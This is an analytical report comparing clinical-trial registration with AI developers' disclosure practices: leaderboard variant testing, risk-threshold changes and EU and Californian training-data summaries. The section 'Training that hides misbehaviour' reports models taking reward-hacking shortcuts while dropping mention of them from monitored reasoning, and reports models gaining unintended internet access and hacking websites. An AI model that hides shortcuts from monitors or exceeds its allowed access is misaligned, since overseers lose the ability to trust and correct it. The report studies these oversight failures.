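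They counted any attached write-up as a full plan, whatever its quality, which could make the effect look smaller than it is. Economists' plans are often incomplete. Heirene and colleagues summarise Ofosu and Posner's assessment of 195 plans in economics and political science. Only about half adequately described the hypotheses, the main variables and the statistical model, and more than a third of the papers that followed left out at least one registered hypothesis.

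A team could also file its plan when the trial was nearly over, and only 29 of the 314 articles described trials registered before they began. The American Economic Association's journals have required authors to register field experiments since January 2018, but only 35 per cent of the results in those journals came from trials that met even the looser definition.

Brodeur and colleagues also found that the distribution of test statistics was smooth around 1.96 for trials whose plans discussed statistical power, but had a bump just above 1.96 for trials whose plans did not. This comparison was not in their own pre-analysis plan, and they labelled it exploratory. Economists' trials also had fewer problems to fix than other kinds of research. An earlier study using the same method found that journals were 4.72 times as likely to publish significant results as insignificant ones from studies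 using instrumental variables, a technique for inferring causes without an experiment.

### Accepting the plan before there are results

In a Registered Report, researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect data. Reviewers criticise the plan, the researchers revise it, and the editors can accept the paper in principle, which commits the journal to publishing it whatever the study finds. Some journals began offering this format in 2013. An ordinary preregistration has no reviewer who can demand more detail while the study can still change, and it doesn't guarantee publication if the result is disappointing.

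A 2021 study by Scheel and colleagues, which both Poole's and van den Akker's teams cite, looked at the first hypothesis in each paper. That hypothesis was supported in 44 per cent of Registered Reports and 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers.

The 96 per cent can't be an honest success rate. Suppose a fraction *t* of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, and that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The expected share of significant results is

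0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*).

Even if every hypothesis were true, this would be only 80 per cent. If half were true, it would be 42.5 per cent, close to the figure for Registered Reports.

Some of the gap has other causes. Van den Akker and colleagues note that Scheel's team counted partial support as positive, which would raise the 96 per cent figure. The ordinary papers were a random sample from a search for the phrase "test the hypothesis", so they were not matched to the Registered Reports by topic. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, since the format protects them if the idea fails. Even so, 52 points is a large gap for these explanations to account for.

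Parapsychologists tried something similar long before other psychologists. According to Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, the early version produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles did. This case is useful because most scientists think psychic powers don't exist, so the drop probably reflects fewer errors.

Registered Reports still need checking. Claesen and colleagues cite a review by Hardwicke and Ioannidis, which found that journals had accepted some plans in principle without those plans being available to readers. In those cases, an outsider has to trust that the editors compared the finished paper with the plan.

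### The objection from exploration

A plan restricts only what researchers may present as a test of a prediction. They can still run any other analysis and label it exploratory. The specific diary plan allows this, and Claesen and colleagues did not count labelled exploration as a deviation. This answers some psychologists' objection that planning everything in advance leads to dull papers and discourages researchers from following up surprises.

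There is some evidence on whether preregistration makes research worse. In van den Akker's 193 pairs, preregistered papers averaged 18.3 citations, compared with 15.1 for the others, and spent about as long in review (258 days versus 269). The preregistered papers had all earned a badge or a prize, and all were published, so the comparison leaves out studies that never reached a journal. Brodeur and colleagues cite research by Ofosu and Posner, which found that economics working papers with a pre-analysis plan were slightly less likely to be published but more likely to appear in one of the top five journals.

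*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a more direct test, in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the two groups about equally for novelty and creativity, and the Registered Reports much higher for rigour. However, reviewers can't rate an idea that a team dropped because it wasn't in the plan.

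The time that detailed plans require is easier to establish. A thorough plan can take a long time to write, and Brodeur and colleagues expect this to be hardest on early-career researchers and those with little research assistance. They leave open whether the gain in credibility would justify requiring such plans more widely.

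## How far do lessons from trials carry over to training runs?

Clinical trials and training runs both end with someone who has a stake in the results deciding which ones to publish. Registering a trial can limit that choice, at least when the researchers commit to something specific and somebody checks. Whether a similar record would constrain AI developers depends on how closely training runs resemble trials.

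| Element | Clinical trial | AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Question fixed in advance | Does this treatment beat the comparison in these patients? | Often little more than "make the next model better", though a developer can fix questions about particular dangers |
| Primary outcome | One measure, named in the registry | Many benchmark scores, with no duty to call one of them the main result |
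| Start date | The day the first participant enrols | Each run has one, but a released model rests on many runs, and some of those build on older models |
| Number of attempts | Countable where each trial has a public entry | Known to the developer, and partly to whoever runs an outside test |
| Outside gatekeeper | Journal editors and, for a new drug, the FDA | None before release under the EU, Californian and New York laws |
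| Rival who reads the filing | Learns a competitor's plans but usually can't copy a patented drug | Could use a disclosed method in its own next model |
| Regulator who sees raw data | The FDA, in confidence, when a company seeks approval | The AI Office can request a file that describes the training, which need not include the logs |

Trials and training runs are most alike in that a team can make many attempts and publish only one, and readers can't correct for attempts they don't know about.

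### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The closest AI counterpart to selective reporting happened on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts these battles into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

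1 / (1 + 10ˣ), where x = (B's score − A's score) / 400.

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of battles, and a lead of 17 points about 52 per cent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited 243 models from 42 providers using records of two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 live battles in early 2025 to trace unreleased, anonymous models to their makers. In the run-up to Meta's release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site, Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. A company could test all its variants and publish only the score of the one it released.

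Earlier leaderboard changes had hinted at this. A Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took first place a day later. Models take longer than a week to develop, so Singh and colleagues infer that the companies were testing several at once.

How much a company gains this way depends on how widely the variants' scores spread. As with repeated benchmark tests, the best of 10 scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 scores 1.87 above, and the best of 50 scores 2.25 above. Dividing a claimed gain by the number for that many variants gives the standard deviation the claim implies.

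| Estimate | Variants tested | Gain in score | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 points | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, description of the simulation | 20 | About 50 points | 27 |
| Arena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | About 11 points | 5 |

The two figures from Singh and colleagues are inconsistent, though both describe the same kind of simulation. Arena objected that the team had picked the spread arbitrarily, which would make the size of the gain an assumption rather than a finding. This is a fair criticism of the simulation, but the team also ran a live test.

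The research team, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a company that submits many variants and keeps the highest-scoring one benefits from that noise. The margin around each copy was about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95 per cent interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead implies winning only about 53 per cent of battles. In the ranking,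 though, 17 points was enough to separate two copies of the same model by several places, and companies advertise their rank.

Arena's better argument is that the advantage from luck shrinks over time. Visitors keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes don't depend on how the company chose it. If a company picks a variant based on 2,000 votes and the model then collects 2,000 more, the lucky margin halves. But a launch probably gets most of its publicity in the first few days, when the margin is largest. New votes also correct only for luck, so a variant that Arena's visitors really prefer will keep its lead. Arena considers this a good thing because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Arena is right only if its visitors' taste matches what other users need.

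The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues disclose that Cohere competes on the leaderboard and that they began their audit after noticing how rarely the site showed one of Cohere's models. Equal access would address the complaint about favouritism, but readers would still see only the score that each company chose to keep. The software developer Simon Willison made this point when Arena first responded, and thought its reply had not addressed it.

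Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each company can test at once, for example to three. Arena announced more modest plans, which did not include publishing the withdrawn scores. It would state that all providers may test several variants, and mark which models it has retired. The audit found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, while its official list of retired models named 47. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A company that tests exactly ten would avoid the label, although the best of ten identical copies would still score about 17 points too high on the same assumptions.

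The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* named Meta in its first version and refers to "one provider" in the NeurIPS conference version, but it keeps the count of 27 variants and the criticism of selective disclosure.

A company has to submit each variant to Arena to get votes, so the operator should already have a list of attempts that the company can't edit. The operator would only have to publish it. By contrast, researchers who want to know how many trials a drug company ran depend on the company having registered them all.

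### Training without a fixed plan

The comparison is weaker for the training itself. Investigators in a blinded trial don't know who received the treatment until the end, and they try to change as little as possible along the way. A training team watches its results constantly and acts on them. If the error rate stops falling, engineers may change the mix of data or go back to an earlier checkpoint, and if the model finds a way to cheat on its tasks, they rewrite the scoring rule. Because these decisions are most of the work, psychologists' objection that plans discourage exploration applies to nearly all of a training run, compared with part of an ordinary study.

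An auditor who applied COMPare's method to a training run, finding the earliest plan and listing every departure from it, would learn very little, because the plan would be out of date within days and most departures would be improvements. The dated version histories on ClinicalTrials.gov offer a model for handling these changes. A developer could log each change to the data, the scoring rule or the safety tests with its date and a sentence of explanation. Since software already logs the settings, the extra work would mostly be writing down the reasons.

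Developers can still fix some things in advance, especially how they will test for dangerous abilities and what result would make them hold a model back. Like a trial's primary outcome, these commitments can shift. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes that the company had reworded its risk thresholds. The one for new biological weapons now covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts, leaving out other ways it might help. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the rest. He expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way around it.

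This differs from outcome switching because Anthropic published the new wording, so an outsider could compare the two versions. The comparison with trials also suggests a stricter rule, under which a new threshold would apply only to models whose testing has not begun. A company could then correct a bad threshold without choosing the correction to suit a particular model.

### Who could refuse the product

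Medical journals can turn away an unregistered trial, and drug companies need FDA approval to sell a new drug, but AI developers can release a model and write about it later. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google was offering its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. At an international summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to publish this kind of information. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the model had been tested before release.

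Google published a model card later, and a governance expert told Fortune that it was meagre. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. This was before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so the companies were breaking or stretching voluntary promises. A large developer that did the same under California's SB 53 would risk a civil penalty, but it could still sell the model in the meantime.

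A leaderboard could take over part of the journals' role by refusing to rank a model unless its developer lets the site publish every variant's score, which is essentially Singh and colleagues' first recommendation. But a leaderboard operator has less bargaining power than a journal editor. A leading medical journal rejects far more papers than it prints, so it loses little if one team publishes elsewhere. A leaderboard without the newest models from OpenAI or Google would be much less interesting to visitors. Large customers, such as governments and hospitals, may be better placed to insist on records, because developers want their contracts.

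### A small number of firms

Much of what we know about trial registration comes from large samples. Decker and Ottaviani had thousands of p-values, and their comparison of trials from the same sponsor was still inconclusive. Too few companies train the most capable models for this kind of analysis, so an investigator would have to judge each model individually.

Individual checks are practical when there are few cases. COMPare's volunteers spent at most seven hours on a trial. If a regulator spent a hundred times as long, 700 hours, on each of ten frontier models a year, the work would take 7,000 hours, or about four full-time staff. The FDA has had to work out which of thousands of studies the reporting law covers before it can send a letter, but an AI regulator would have so few companies to contact that it could phone them all in an afternoon.

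Public rankings may work less well on AI companies because there are so few of them. Universities improved their reporting partly because some were visibly worse than others. If the largest AI companies all publish very little, a ranking won't embarrass any of them. A regulator may also hesitate to penalise a company that employs thousands of people in the state or supplies the government, a difficulty that rarely arises when the results of a minor drug trial are overdue.

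### What secrecy is worth

A drug company usually patents a compound before testing it on patients, so rivals can read the trial's registry entry but can't copy the drug. Training methods mostly have no such protection. If a developer published the exact mix of data and the scoring rules behind a strong model, competitors could try them the same week. Anthropic removed some passages from its public risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, partly because they would reveal commercially sensitive information. Its technical staff could read the full text, and the company said that some external reviewers would too. It planned to ask those readers whether the cuts were appropriate. That is better than no check, although the company chooses the reviewers.

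Secrecy is a strong reason not to publish a training recipe, but a much weaker reason not to publish facts about how a company tested its model. A rival learns almost nothing useful from the number of variants a company tried on a leaderboard, or from the date it last changed a danger threshold, and these facts would do the most to expose selective reporting. For commercially valuable details, AI regulators could copy drug regulation, where the registry entry is public and the FDA sees the patient-level data in confidence. The EU's AI law has the same two levels, with a public summary and a confidential file. But the file is the provider's own description of the training, so a regulator would need the underlying logs to check it.

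### Matching the record to the practice

No single document would expose every bad practice, and the most informative record for one may be useless for another.

#### Undisclosed data

If the concern is training on material without permission, the useful record is a dated inventory of datasets that lists each one's source and the terms on which the developer obtained it. The inventory has to be detailed enough for an outsider to look up a particular book or website, because a general category such as "publicly available web pages" fits almost any work.

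Google's disclosures about web crawling can be true without showing which pages it trained on. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on openness, gave Google the point for web crawling because Google names its crawlers and explains how publishers can opt out of training. Publishers can find independent evidence of those crawlers' visits in their own server logs. But Google's main crawler also collects pages for its search engine, so a visit doesn't show that a page was used to train a model. Only an inventory of the training data could show that, and technical checks on the finished model might then help confirm the inventory.

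#### Contaminated tests

Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's questions and has also memorised a random tenth of the benchmark from its training data. It will score

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64 per cent.

To expose leaked test questions, a developer would have to search the training data for them, record how many it found, and report separate scores for the leaked questions and the rest. Recorded dates can also help rule out some leaks. If the record shows that data collection closed in March and the test first appeared in June, the questions are very unlikely to have leaked from the web, though fine-tuning might still have introduced them.

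Summaries of finished models rarely allow this kind of check. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes part of the training material as "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems". There may be nothing wrong with this, but a reader who wants to judge the model's mathematics scores can't tell from that phrase whether the corpus overlapped with the tests.

A milder practice is to train on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model three times with the same training budget, taking 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the data from Chatbot Arena. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the style of the site, rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent with 70 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI judge rather than human voters scores ArenaHard, so the gain might not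 carry over to the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6 per cent correlation between the two, but it was measured across many different models and may not hold for one trained on this style of question. A search for exact copies of test questions would not detect this practice. The record would have to include the share of training data that came from the test's users, which large companies could easily supply because they receive the questions visitors put to their models.

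#### Selective scores

The best record of test attempts is a log kept by whoever runs the test, like Arena's, because a developer could leave embarrassing attempts off its own list without anyone noticing. Such a log works only if the developer can't practise in private. Many benchmarks publish their questions, so a company can run them a hundred times on its own computers and report the best result. For these benchmarks, a developer could file the name of the test, the exact instructions and the number of runs before the final attempt, much as the psychologists with the specific diary plan did, but this would not rule out earlier secret runs. Having an outside organisation keep the questions private and count every attempt would solve most of this problem.

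#### Training that hides misbehaviour

Penalizing a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning is the hardest practice to detect, and developers may do it by accident. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use software to check this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a promising but fragile safeguard and urges developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. A model penalized for writing about cheating may stop writing about it but continue to cheat.

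Google measured this effect in one of its own training runs, where the scoring put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, rose by 26 per cent in the model's solutions, while words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often throughout training, so the pressure probably caused the model to mention them less.

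Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a given number of tasks at the start, and that the signs in its solutions track the true number. It would have left 112 of them out of its reasoning. By the end, it would have taken 1,260 shortcuts in the same number of tasks and left out 459, about four times as many. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the number of disclosed shortcuts fall from 888 to 801 and concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

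A summary of a finished model can leave all of this out. Google analysed a small run that was "not part of any production model", so it had no reason to mention that run in a document about the models it sells. If a production run had put the same pressure on the reasoning, the summary might still have listed only "reinforcement learning" among the methods, and the final tests would have found a model that seldom mentioned cheating, which would look reassuring. Google could see the problem because it had results from the beginning and end of the run and knew that the scoring had put pressure on the reasoning. Exposing this practice would therefore require a history of the run, including what information the scoring process had access to at each stage, every change to the scoring rules, and samples of the model's work from several checkpoints.

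Such histories are useful only if somebody reads them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how a technical error at Anthropic let the scoring process see the written reasoning in about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error had already affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it. Outsiders know about it because the company reported it. Redwood, an AI safety research group, estimates that checking 100 random examples of what the scoring process received would probably have caught the mistake. The arithmetic supports this, since the chance that none of the 100 would contain an 8 per cent error is

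0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002.

The method can miss rare errors. A separate, earlier error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, so 100 random examples would have had at most about a 1 per cent chance of including an affected one. It is also unclear how much harm these errors did. Redwood's post suggests that Claude models do reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's, but its guess is that other features of Anthropic's training are mainly responsible.

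Mowshowitz describes a larger oversight at the same company. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Those records let it find out what had happened, but a rule that required only record-keeping would not have made anyone look sooner.

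Ordinary decisions can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, so a record limited to errors would miss some of the causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture make it better at solving problems without written reasoning. These are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but OpenAI expects the trend to make more capable models harder to monitor.

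The question became practical in September 2026, when safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written a 2025 request that developers evaluate and report how readable their models' reasoning is. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers report this in a filing to the AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

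## What have the AI mandates produced so far?

Much of what developers send the AI Office is confidential, so outsiders can judge these laws mainly by the EU's public training-data summaries and the public data filings under California's AB 2013. Researchers have been counting and grading the EU summaries since January 2026. There is much less evidence on whether any developer trains its models differently because of these laws.

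### Filing before and after enforcement began

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it or fine providers until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they may leave gaps where they can't recover the information, as long as they explain why.

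Large developers mostly did not comply during that year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), a December commentary by a European policy group, describes three cases. Since the duty began, OpenAI had released GPT-5, Google had released Gemini 3 and the French company Mistral had released its 3-series models, but none had published a summary on the official template. Each had instead written a sentence or a short paragraph in another document. All three had signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to publishing the summary.

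*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, January 2026) reported the first systematic search for public summaries of training content. The researchers, from Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla, checked search engines, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports, and found five summaries. One, for Microsoft's Phi-4, followed the template only loosely, and Microsoft had not labelled it as a public summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. As late as 24 March, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) counted only four providers with summaries, all of them small or open-source.

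The Lab has kept counting since then.

| Date of count | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | No count |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Current list, December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The AI Accountability Lab found 34 more summaries between January and the first week of enforcement, and another 41 in the following four months, so the rise began before the AI Office could issue fines and continued afterwards. The Lab dated summaries by when it found them, and some may have been online for weeks before anyone noticed. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes finding some almost by accident, because there is no official register and companies publish them wherever they like.

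In a separate count made at some point before August, Maynard (*What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*) found summaries for 11 models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. The Lab had summaries from all three by 7 August, so they probably published as the deadline approached. Maynard thinks the missing companies were mostly relying on the extra time allowed for older models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's 3-series came out four months after the duty began. The Lab also lists six Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, as requiring a summary that it could not find. The threat of a fine fits the timing better than the extra time does.

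Chinese companies were among the next to publish summaries. On 7 August the Lab found only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission had picked companies that had not published the summary or had not answered informal enquiries. The Lab's list now includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. This looks like the response to the FDA's letters about missing trial results, after which most recipients filed without being fined. But the Commission has not named the companies it wrote to, so nobody outside can check whether these three received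 requests.

The total of 80 summaries overstates progress in one respect, because 16 still await a grade. Twelve of those are Microsoft's, including some for Phi models from 2023 and 2024 that needed no summary until 2027. The share of models needing a summary that have one has not improved. The Lab had found summaries for 39 of 59 models in August (66 per cent) and for 80 of 126 by December (63 per cent).

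#### Who decides which models count

That comparison depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the Lab could find none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna, OpenAI may not have to publish one for Sol. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, but it publishes single documents for whole families of models and could argue that these cover some of the 14. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how the models were trained, which the summaries should help explain.

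New York City has had a similar problem with an earlier AI law, which since July 2023 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, which is under 5 per cent, and 13 of the required notices to applicants. But employers had wide discretion to decide whether their software fell under the law, so a missing audit did not prove a violation. Nearly all of the published audits met a common rule of thumb for discrimination, possibly because employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

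This is harder to do under the EU rule, because the AI Office can ask a provider directly why a model has no summary. But New York's experience suggests that the number of filings will mean little until the AI Office says which model versions need their own summaries.

### How good the summaries are

Blankvoort and colleagues built their grading system from the official template, a six-page form about the model, its data sources, and how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. They broke the form into 242 small checks, such as whether it gives the provider's name. An evaluator gives each check 1 point if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or useless, then multiplies the points by a weight for importance. A provider that half answers a question with a weight of 3 and fully answers one with a weight of 1 would earn 2.5 of 4 points, or 62.5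 per cent.

The checks determine two grades. *Transparency* covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. *Usefulness* covers whether readers can find the document, understand it and act on it, for instance by asking a company to stop copying their website. The grades exclude checks that don't apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data can leave those fields blank without lowering its grades.

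The scoring method has weaknesses. One person scored each summary and a second reviewed the result with the first, so there are no independent scores to compare. Blankvoort and colleagues also describe the overall grade as an average of the section scores, but some of their published figures don't fit that. They give Hugging Face's SmolLM3 model 86 per cent for usefulness and the Polish model Bielik 71, while averaging the section scores gives about 70 for SmolLM3 and 83 for Bielik. Perhaps the overall score uses weights that the paper doesn't describe, but small differences between grades still shouldn't count for much. The gap between the best and worst summaries is far too wide for these problems to explain. Apertus, a model from the publicly funded Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93 per cent for transparency and 97 for usefulness, and Phi-4 scored 33 and 25.

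The same divide appears in the AI Accountability Lab's current list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades 64 summaries. The table shows a selection of providers.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+ and B+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
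| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ and C | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+ to D | C to F |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

All 17 graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after enforcement began, got the same two grades as the summary for GPT-5.2, which came out months before. Enforcement seems to have led the largest companies to publish more documents, but not better ones.

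Cost is not a good excuse for this. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small research teams can complete the form, rich companies can too. The comparison is a little unfair to large companies, though, because small open projects often have less to declare. Apertus and SmolLM3 used no user data and did no crawling of their own, and Bria, an Israeli image company, trained only on licensed material. Each "no" on the form removes a set of follow-up questions. A company with its own crawlers, licences, user data and synthetic data has to answer nearly every question, so it has more chances to lose points.

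#### What the large companies leave out

Most of the missing details are ones that people outside the company could use. Many developers declare that they trained on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but don't say which of its dated editions they used. A publisher that knew the edition could search the archive for its own pages. The template also asks which websites a company's crawlers copied most, but in August the Lab found no provider that had named them. Mistral had not named its crawler either, so website owners could not tell which crawler to block.

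Other answers barely address the question. Asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Some providers wrote that they "may use" a filter against illegal content, without saying whether they did. The Lab accuses most providers of ticking boxes to avoid real compliance. It can't prove intent, but companies do know the names of the crawlers they run.

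The form limits what readers can learn even from honest answers. It has three size bands for text, and the largest starts at 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Maynard found SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5. Providers also report whether they used each type of source, but not how much, so a company that licensed a single archive would tick the same box as one that licensed nearly everything.

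Still, the summaries have revealed some facts that companies had not published in a comparable form before. OpenAI and Meta declared that they train on user data, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 declared that they do not. Anthropic and Mistral file separate summaries for models in the same family, which often differ in important ways.

Nobody has audited these answers, so a high grade shows that a provider filled in the form well but doesn't show that its answers are true. Food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, can be inaccurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 per cent of the foods the FDA sampled in 1994 had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA later stopped doing random checks.

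#### California's filings

California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and provides no template for disclosures. Two weeks later, the law firm Goodwin compared the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic addressed each of the statute's twelve items and added explanations, for instance that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler. OpenAI wrote a shorter summary and did not say how it collects public data. Neither company named any datasets. Goodwin expected other developers to copy this approach, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) also took the two filings as a sign of how companies would read the law.

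OpenAI's filing under AB 2013 adds little to what the company had already published. In August 2025, before the law applied, OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5 on public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. In the filing, it repeats those categories and adds synthetic data. It also discloses that the datasets include material that "may be protected by copyright" and that they may contain personal information. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes one more new fact, that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator would learn almost nothing from the filing about whether a model was trained on her drawings.

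Voluntary disclosure was not making up for gaps in mandatory disclosure. Training data was still among the most opaque subjects in the December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on openness (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, though the researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies. IBM scored highest by a wide margin, with 95, but it still appears to have missed a legal filing, since the AI Accountability Lab could find no EU summary for any of four recent models in IBM's Granite family.

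### xAI's case against disclosure

Three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI, the maker of the Grok models, sued to stop California from enforcing it. The company, now called SpaceXAI, makes three constitutional arguments:

- California is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes a further complaint that the state favours some content over other content, since it exempts security and military systems but not, say, creative-writing models.
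- The sources, sizes and types of its datasets are trade secrets, and making it publish them takes its property without compensation.
- The law is too vague to follow, because it doesn't define terms such as "dataset" or say how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal treated the filings as commercial speech, meaning information that helps customers choose a product. The state can compel such speech if doing so directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no customer could use facts about training data, for example to check whether a model had learned from medical sources. He also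 thought the law's list of twelve topics was clear enough.

But Bernal wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later, in part because further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. The vaguer the filings California accepts, the harder it is to argue that they help anyone, but demanding more detail would strengthen xAI's trade-secret argument.

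In its trade-secret argument to the appeals court, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. That is plausible for archives it has licensed or material it has commissioned, but much less plausible for the open web, because Open Future and others think that all the major developers draw on largely the same public pages. California replies that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. xAI has also filed summaries in both California and the EU, so it can evidently write one without revealing what it considers most valuable.

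A Ninth Circuit appeals panel heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. One judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law stays in force in the meantime.

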